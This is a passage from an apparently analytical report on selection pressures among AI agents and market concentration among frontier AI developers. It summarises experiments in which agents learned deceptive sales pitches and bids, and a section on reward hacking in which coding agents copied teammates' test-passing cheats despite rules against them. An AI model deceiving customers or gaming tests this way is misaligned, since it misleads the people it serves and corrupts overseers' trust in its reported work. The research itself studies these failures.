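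Even a successful merger might not allow enough time to make the risks very small. Lifland argues that this would require many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He therefore favours a pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that a coalition that shares its research is in effect another project, and could gain a decisive advantage. An agreement that only slowed development would not change the number of developers. A merger would reduce that number, and probably the number of lineages too, but its pooled chips could run as many copies as before.

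## Experiments: populations of AI agents under selection

Theory leaves open how quickly competition changes AI agents and how much variety it removes. Since 2024, researchers have studied both questions in small populations of agents. The researchers choose what earns a reward, which agents survive and how the survivors pass on their traits. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is the best controlled of these experiments, because its agents differed only in their system prompts and had no indication that they were competing.

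### Two markets for arithmetic

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. The researchers ran each market ten times.

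In the first round, the agents got 37 per cent of answers right and used about 310 tokens each. At that level, an average agent lost just over 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt after about five rounds. By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94 per cent in the accuracy market and fallen to 10 per cent in the token market, where average output had dropped to 160 tokens. One surviving prompt from the accuracy market begins "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", and one from the token market begins "You are a silent calculator".

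The payments might not have caused these changes. Claude might have tended to add advice about working carefully when it rewrote a parent's prompt, whether or not this paid. Such a tendency is called mutation bias, and the control without payments was there to measure it. Accuracy in the control rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but if it was real, mutation bias could explain about half of the improvement in the accuracy market.

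The bias in Claude's rewrites probably explains less than half of the change in the accuracy market. The control replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74, so Claude rewrote far fewer prompts in the accuracy market and had less opportunity to shift them. Final-round accuracy was also significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control. In the token market, selection worked against the bias and easily outweighed it.

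### Correlated traits

Agents in the token market became less accurate because Claude does arithmetic more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The payment rules did not reward wrong answers. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, a biologists' term for traits that tend to change together because they share an underlying cause. The correlation between them was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment and almost as strong in the control, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from the payment rules.

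The Price equation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent's number of descendants, w, falls in a straight line as its token use, t, rises, so that w = a − bt. Then

Cov(w, accuracy) = −b Cov(t, accuracy)

The right-hand side is negative whenever wordier agents are more accurate. Average accuracy therefore falls, although accuracy appears nowhere in the payment rule.

This result bears on the dispute over whether markets would breed harmful AI. Boudry argued that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a wish to dominate. The token market produced useless agents within 25 rounds, without any agent wishing for anything. Uselessness is a much milder fault than a wish to dominate, though, and the market had no customers who might object to it. A real company that gave nine wrong answers out of ten would soon lose its customers. The result is most relevant to work that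 buyers can't or don't check, where they can compare only prices.

### How many lineages survived

An average of 1.3 lineages of prompts survived in the token market, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the control. The lineages differed in size, and the largest made up 93 per cent of the final population in the token market, 47 per cent in the accuracy market and 32 per cent in the control. If the other lineages divided the rest equally, the effective number of lineages was about 1.2, 3.5 and 5.4 respectively.

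Selection roughly halved the number of surviving lineages in the accuracy market, though the limit of five possible parents accounts for part of this. The raw counts, 5.1 in that market and 6.7 in the control, understate the effect because the accuracy market replaced far fewer agents, and each replacement is a chance for a lineage to disappear. One can estimate how many lineages should survive by luck alone by tracing the final population back to its ancestors. If it has k ancestors among the twenty agents at some moment, the replacement before that moment merges two of them with probability k(k − 1)/380. For the control's 50 or so replacements, this gives about six surviving lineages, close to the 6.7 observed. For the 18 or so in the accuracy market, it gives about ten, compared with the 5.1 observed.

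The accuracy market stopped losing lineages because its agents became profitable. At 94 per cent accuracy, the average agent earned 70 units a round, so few went bankrupt. In the token market, an agent had to answer in fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The average agent still used 160 tokens at the end and lost 60 units a round, so bankruptcies continued. Sustained selection may therefore reduce variety more than harsh selection does. AI developers, who have to replace their models twice a year, are closer to the sustained case.

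Several lineages can also survive without preserving much variety in behaviour. The five or so lineages in the accuracy market had separate origins, but by the end nearly all their agents answered the same questions correctly.

A population of twenty exaggerates the effect of luck. If a tenth of the agents are replaced at random each round, it takes about 180 rounds on average for all the agents in a population of 20 to descend from a single founder, and about 200,000 rounds in a population of 20,000. Selection slows much less as the population grows. By the replicator equation, a type with a 10 per cent advantage needs 31 rounds to grow from one agent in 20 to half the population, and 104 rounds to grow from one in 20,000. So chance should matter little among the many prompts that companies write for their agents, but it could matter a great deal among frontier developers, who are fewer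 than the agents in this experiment.

### The donor game

An earlier experiment had no control for mutation bias. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents play a game in which players take turns giving away some of their resources, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does better by keeping its resources. After twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

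Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over generations, while groups running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little and groups running GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative. The researchers ran only five groups of each model, and the Claude results depended on how much the first generation gave away. Cooperation grew in the three groups whose first generation gave away at least 50 per cent on average, and failed in the two that started at 44 and 47 per cent.

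New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore have grown because of how Claude rewrites advice, even if generous agents were no more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes recognised this possibility but left testing it to later work. Pilgrim and colleagues cited the same problem as a reason for adding a control. The donor game is good evidence that the choice of model affects how a group develops, but weak evidence about selection.

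### Rewards for persuasion

Selection can also act on what a model writes during training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

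The most quoted figures from this work are a 6.3 per cent increase in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both come from Llama, but from different versions of the training. In the version that produced the 14 per cent rise, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in 55.9 per cent of contests, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5 per cent of contests while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

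Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct that El and Zou examined, but it was not always what won over the audience. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under the first version of the training but won almost exactly half of their contests. Since that misconduct brought no advantage, it may have been a side effect of training. A model trained on pitches picked at random would have helped to show whether the audience's choices or the training itself caused the increase, as the control did for the arithmetic agents. The gain in persuasiveness was real, at least for Llama's sales pitches, where human participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

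Agents can also revise their own instructions after losing. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created fifty bidding contests in which two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a profile listing its true abilities and costs, which the client could not see. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. Win rates for the six models tested rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent. The share of conversational turns containing a deceptive claim also rose for every model, for example from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5, even though nobody had told the agents that they could deceive.

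Most of this deception was present before any rewriting, when the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. When the researchers steered the rewriting towards honest strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, although it still made some deceptive claims. The honest strategies did not transfer as well. In nine new situations, Qwen won every time with a strategy steered towards deception and about two thirds of the time with one steered towards honesty.

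Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot do better. Their experiment did not test this, because it allowed each agent only one revision and contained no population in which honest and deceptive agents left different numbers of descendants. The clients also could not discover a false claim after signing and take their business elsewhere. El and Zou's simulated customers never received the product either. Both experiments therefore leave out much of what makes honesty profitable in business, and their results apply best to one-off sales to strangers.

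### Competition between different models

In the experiments so far, each population ran on one model, or at most two. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let three models compete for 512 simulated users. Each user chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users sometimes copied a random peer's choice, and were more likely to if the peer had earned more. The models wrote all their strategies in advance and did not rewrite them, so mutation bias could not arise.

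The agents played three games, in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, the group doubles whatever its members contribute and shares it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the members contribute. In the common pool game, members harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much. The table adds up the selfish and public-spirited users of each model. The effective numbers are calculated from those shares. Welfare runs from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

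| Game and group size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Effective number of models | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 2.7 | 65 |
| Public goods, 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 1.7 | 4 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 2.6 | 57 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 1.3 | 23 |
| Common pool, 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 1.4 | 91 |
| Common pool, 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 2.7 | 15 |

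No model did best in every setting. GPT-5.4 Mini took over two of the games when groups were large, and Gemini took over the common pool game when groups were small. Behaviour varied less than the choice of model. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish instructions in every game. In the common pool game with large groups, the effective number of models remained 2.7 out of three, but most users still gave their models selfish instructions, and nearly everyone was poor as a result.

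The simulation makes it easy for models to coexist. Even when a peer had earned the highest possible payoff and the user the lowest, the user copied the peer only 73 per cent of the time, and occasional random changes brought back models that had died out. But users had no brand loyalty and paid nothing to switch, which makes takeovers easier than in a real market. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups always carried a greater risk of a bad outcome.

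*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems by having them compete for users who remember past answers. In the demonstration, ten simulated users asked six models 500 factual questions. Each user favoured models that had answered correctly before but occasionally tried others. A seventh model then entered, and the users continued asking questions.

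In two simulations, users became concentrated on fewer models after a new competitor entered. When Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven models, arrived late, the Herfindahl index rose from 1,941 to 2,430, so the effective number of models fell from 5.2 to 4.1. In the second simulation, Qwen3 was there from the start and DeepSeek V3.2, a model of middling accuracy, arrived late, and the effective number fell from 3.1 to 2.6. DeepSeek's arrival may have had little to do with this fall, since users were still learning that Qwen3 was best and might have moved to it anyway. A simulation without a new entrant would have shown how much of the fall was due to DeepSeek.

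Qwen3 also gained from entering early. Once all seven models were present, it received 58 per cent of the questions in the market where it was present from the start and 36 per cent in the market it had entered late. If users had divided their questions in proportion to the models' scores on a standard test, it would have received 29 per cent in both. The pattern looks like tipping, though with only ten users the exact figures mean little.

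Whether one agent can take all the work also depends on how much it can do at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a freelance marketplace and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets almost everything. Unlike a person, an AI agent can run many copies of itself and accept every job it wins, so agents with good reputations took a disproportionate share. But when the number of job types rose from 1 to 64 and agents had a separate reputation for each, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.24. The niches described in ecological theory appeared even though the agents in this test acted at random.

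Chiu and colleagues had eight language models and two simple programs compete in the same marketplace, and limited each agent to three of the sixteen jobs on offer in a round, or 19 per cent. No competitor won more than 15 per cent of the market, but this is weak evidence of healthy competition because the limit prevented any agent from dominating. Limited supply may also have kept concentration low in *Market-Bench*, where Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had twenty models bid for stock and resell it. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, stayed in the range that economists consider competitive, even though a few models made most of the profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 36,589 on starting funds of 22,500, while GPT-4o earned 7,619.

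Buyers can cause concentration too, without any selection among sellers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language-model agents choose carriers for their clients. The agents crowded onto a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a track record, because they all had the same preferences. A limit on each carrier's capacity spread the work out again within days. If many companies let copies of one model choose their suppliers, those companies may behave like a single large customer.

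The number of survivors in these markets therefore depends heavily on rules that the researchers chose, and it is not a forecast of how many AI developers will survive. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real markets. More types of work should leave room for more specialists, and limits on capacity should protect weaker sellers for as long as the limits last. But real developers have to recover the cost of training a model, and none of the competitors in these simulations had to. The experiments are better evidence about competition between agents and prompts, which are cheap to create, than about competition between the companies that make the models.

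### Cheating that spreads without descent

A behaviour can also spread when no agent dies or has offspring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

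When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' previous submissions. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Part of the effect arose because cheating appeared to be allowed. After reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work. But the file also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code failed. In another experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading while other agents could still read them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated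 anyway.

Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and had one agent in each network cheat in every round. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating by the end was only 12 per cent. The number of developers, lineages and running copies stayed the same throughout, and only the mix of behaviours changed.

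The agents in these experiments did not keep cheating for long. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating could last longer if companies gave their agents a permanent shared memory, or trained new models on work that the system had accepted.

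Models also differed in how readily they copied cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, while GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent after it saw one. A network of different models might therefore slow the spread, but Vaid's networks each used only one model. It is also unclear which models are safest. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

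That study also connects imitation with selection. Many systems send each task to whichever agent seems likely to do it best, and the researchers found that cheating on tests can bias this choice towards the agents that do it. Those agents then receive more of the work, and more of their teammates see how they cheat.

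## Market data: how many developers are at the frontier

Evidence on how many developers can stay near the frontier has to come from the industry itself, not from simulated markets. The count depends on what is measured and how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count as part of the frontier. For 2026, reasonable counts range from two to at least nine.

### Counting by votes

The longest lists of frontier developers come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

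1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings mean an even split, and a lead of 100 points means 64 per cent of the votes.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the ratings of the leading developers' best models in March 2026. Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. With a gap of only 22 points between first and fourth, people would have preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. In the previous year's edition, the top four models spanned roughly 97 points, so the first would have won about 64 per cent of the votes against the fourth.

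The survey also puts Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) in the top tier, which makes six developers within 79 points. The list covers only selected companies, so it leaves out some developers in that range. Elsewhere the survey gives scores above Alibaba's best for models by two other Chinese developers, ByteDance (1,464; the company behind TikTok) and Z.ai (1,454). Adding them gives the following counts.

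| Largest gap allowed | Leader's expected share of votes at that gap | Developers within the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 54% | 4: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI |
| 50 points | 57% | At least 6: also ByteDance, Z.ai |
| 100 points | 64% | At least 9: also Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 200 points | 76% | At least 10: also Meta |

Nothing in the ratings favours one of these cut-offs over another.

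### Counting by test scores

In November 2026, two developers shared the lead on capability indices, which combine many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A few days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) put OpenAI's newest model roughly level with it. The previous record was 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represents about four months of progress.

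Meta was much further back. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index and Fable 5.2 at 65. It tested the standard Muse Wonder, not the stronger Muse Wonder Full, so Meta's best model may be closer.

The votes and indices disagree partly because the two sets of figures are eight months and several new models apart, but they would probably disagree even if they came from the same day. Most people on Arena ask questions that any good model can answer, then choose by tone or layout, or more or less at random. Suppose two models do equally well on 90 per cent of questions and split those votes evenly, while the better model wins every vote on the hardest 10 per cent. The better model then wins 55 per cent of all votes, which gives it a lead of only 35 points on Arena. On a test of only the hardest questions, it would score 100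 per cent and the other model would score zero.

Developers can also improve their standing on Arena without improving their models much. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argued that a developer could try out or swap variants of a model outside the public record. They also found that extra data from Arena-style conversations raised results on tests derived from Arena. A review of nine popular written tests found that between 2 and 42 per cent of the questions were invalid.

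The votes are the better measure of how many companies can supply a decent chatbot, and they show that many can. The indices are more relevant to whether one developer could leave the others behind, because that depends on the hardest work, such as AI research.

Another way to count developers is by output. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database for 2025, OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Twenty organisations appear in the ranking, and the effective number, calculated from their shares, is about ten. Output is a poor guide to the frontier, because Anthropic made only seven of the models and a developer can raise its total by releasing small, cheap models alongside its best one. The list is more useful for showing that universities have mostly dropped out, since companies made 87 of the models on their own and universities made one.

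### Counting by revenue

Measured by revenue, the number of developers at the frontier is close to two. In November, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, had reached $81 billion, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

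OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than any other company that mainly develops models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that all the others, including Mistral and the Chinese start-ups, had revenue run rates below $1 billion when last measured, in late 2025 or 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, even counting what the Chinese firms make indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

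The effective number of developers is 1.9 when only OpenAI and Anthropic are counted. Adding the six Chinese firms would raise it only to 2.3 if they shared another $13 billion equally, although the plain count would go from two to eight.

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI, the other leader, records only its own share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) roughly estimates that sales through cloud companies made up 20 to 25 per cent of what Anthropic earned from serving its models in 2025. If that proportion still holds, and Anthropic recorded only a fifth of those sales, as OpenAI did until 2026, its run rate would be $65–68 billion and its lead over OpenAI would be about half as large.

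These figures also leave out a great deal of revenue. The research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, estimated in August that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic then had about $105 billion of it. The effective number of sellers would be 2.7 if a single company earned all the rest, and 6.9 if thousands of small companies shared it. Google's share is hard to estimate because much of its AI improves products it already sells, such as search advertising, and the money this brings in isn't recorded as AI revenue.

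Revenue figures also understate competition from China, because Chinese models are priced low. A company that charges a tenth as much as its rivals earns a tenth of their revenue for the same amount of work. Chinese models' share of use may therefore be much larger than their 10 per cent share of revenue. But the fixed-cost argument concerns revenue, because revenue pays for the next model.

### Counting by computing power

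Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
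| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The squares of the shares add up to 0.222, so the effective number of developers among the five is about 4.5. The ranges for the developers' figures are wide, but the effective number stays between 3.6 and 4.9 wherever in those ranges the true figures lie.

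Some of the estimates are much more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by using Nvidia's sales of each type. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave nearly the same answer. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it starts from a rival's claim, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap than the memo does, unless Anthropic pays less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how much of the parent company's capacity goes to frontier AI and how much to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people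 see.

The effective number of 4.5 covers only the five developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) treats the leading Chinese companies as frontier developers in principle but does not cover them yet, because its researchers know the American industry better. The five together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 38 per cent of the world's working total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million. The rest went to smaller developers, to companies that run open-weight models, and to systems for recommending videos, generating images or studying proteins. If all these other users were tiny, the effective number of users of AI computing power worldwide would be about 31. The true number is lower, because some of them, such as Google's advertising business, are very large.

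The ranking by computing power is also very different from the ranking by votes. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, had the least computing power of the five but came second on Arena three months later. OpenAI had the most and came fourth. One reason is that total capacity includes the chips that answer customers' questions. OpenAI used about half of its capacity to serve around a billion people in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. The two companies' research capacities were probably closer than their total capacities.

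### Who owns the chips

Most of this capacity belongs to companies other than the developers that use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for almost half of the capacity that the five frontier developers used, but they owned hardly any of it. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted to developing AI that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

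Renting chips makes it easier to enter the market, because a new developer can start with a few thousand and doesn't have to build a data centre. But renting becomes expensive when chips are scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing. A smaller developer might have had to turn customers away instead.

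There are even fewer companies further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing capacity, so the effective number of chip designers is at most 2.8. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading designs. A problem at TSMC would affect every developer in the table at once, however many there were.

### How quickly two developers could use up the rest

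OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. To show how far this could go, Epoch AI took a starting share of 20 per cent and supposed that the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is then

0.20 × (4/3)^t

It doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, which happens after ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years. It passes 80 per cent just before the end of the fifth year.

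Newer data change the inputs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of the world's computing capacity over the past year at 2.6 times, and not three. It also found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The outcome is very sensitive to these rates:

| Yearly growth of the two | Yearly growth of the world's stock | Time for the share to double | Time from 20% to 80% |
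|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

The bottom row may understate growth in computing power, because the newer growth rates measure spending. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so if spending triples in a year, computing power should nearly quadruple. But heavy demand raised chip rental prices by about 30 per cent in 2026, which would cancel a year of that improvement.

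At a combined share of 80 per cent, the two leaders would limit the effective number of users to about 3, even if they were equal and all the others were tiny. Their share would probably start growing more slowly well before it reached 100 per cent, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as factories produce new ones. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling after that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, which it could afford only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Companies were already on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on those chips and data centres in 2026.

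The leaders could also lose the money that pays for their expansion. OpenAI's revenue did not grow for two months in the autumn of 2026, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but a five-year extrapolation depends on customer spending continuing to grow.

### xAI: a fast rise and a partial retreat

Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on Arena within 17 months of its founding and second place by March 2026. It did so by building its own data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. So a newcomer with enough money could still catch up in ability long after OpenAI had become widely known.

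xAI didn't win many customers. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was one of the developers with a revenue run rate below $1 billion. In blind comparisons, people liked its answers and Anthropic's almost equally, but Anthropic had at least nine times the revenue by the end of 2025. xAI's obstacle was the market rather than its technology. Votes from people who pay nothing are weak evidence of what a company will pay for, and Anthropic had built its business largely by selling agents that write software.

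In May 2026 SpaceX began leasing part of this computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX had rushed to build the data centres for xAI, but Musk said xAI did not need all of their capacity, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. The monthly payment will rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

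The lease soon became the larger part of SpaceX's AI business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. A single customer paid SpaceX about $5 billion in that quarter, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a press report that this customer was Anthropic. If so, about two thirds of the division's revenue came from a competitor. The rest included revenue from a lease to Google, the social network X, and xAI's model, Grok.

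A transfer like this reduces the effective number of developers even though no developer leaves the market. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 table lowers the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2.

SpaceX told the American securities regulator that if Anthropic ended its lease, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because computing power was so scarce. While the shortage lasts, then, a data centre is not a sunk cost in Sutton's sense. That makes entering the market less risky, since a developer whose model fails can lease its data centre to others. It also makes it easier to give up, and the chips then tend to go to whoever has the most paying customers.

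SpaceX is still trying to compete. It was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and it agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool and could supply some of the customers that xAI lacked. Either side can end the leases on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which runs until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic therefore depends on a competitor for a large part of its capacity, which that competitor could take back within months.

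### DeepSeek and the Chinese developers

DeepSeek entered with far less money. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, had an Arena rating of 1,400 a few weeks later, five points below the best American model. American technology shares temporarily lost more than $1 trillion because investors worried that developers would no longer need so many chips.

DeepSeek's training method for R1 helps explain the low cost. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to compare each answer's score with an expected score, and many developers trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate that expected score. DeepSeek instead had the model write a group of answers to the same problem, scored them by fixed rules, and compared each answer with the rest of its group. It therefore needed neither a critic nor answers labelled by people. DeepSeek published the method, so the next entrant could use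 it too.

Osawa's *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles* describes how the "six little dragons", Chinese start-ups that had led the country's AI effort for two years, were struggling in early 2025. One of the six, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. Anyone who had dismissed the struggling start-ups in early 2025 would have excluded a developer that was competing with the leaders 18 months later.

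The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the frontier at least six months earlier than many people who follow the industry closely, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had expected, according to Fortune (2026). In May, ten weeks before the model came out, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). He may have been right about cyber capabilities, because in October Epoch AI still found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in them. A developer can match the leaders on general benchmarks and be well behind them on a particular skill, so the number of developers at the frontier depends partly on which capabilities are measured.

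American export controls, which were meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, evidently did not stop these companies from coming close to the frontier. The controls may have slowed them down, but nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been otherwise. A company that can train one excellent model may still lack the chips to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

The Chinese developers' main difficulty seems to be making money. Their low prices attracted American customers, and Fortune reported that even some very large companies were quietly using Chinese models to cut their AI bills. But if six leading firms share a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, each earns on average about a sixtieth of that total, or roughly $2 billion a year. That would not pay for one quarter of Anthropic's computing. These developers can stay close to the frontier as long as following remains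 much cheaper than leading, or a parent company or investors make up the difference.

### Meta's second attempt

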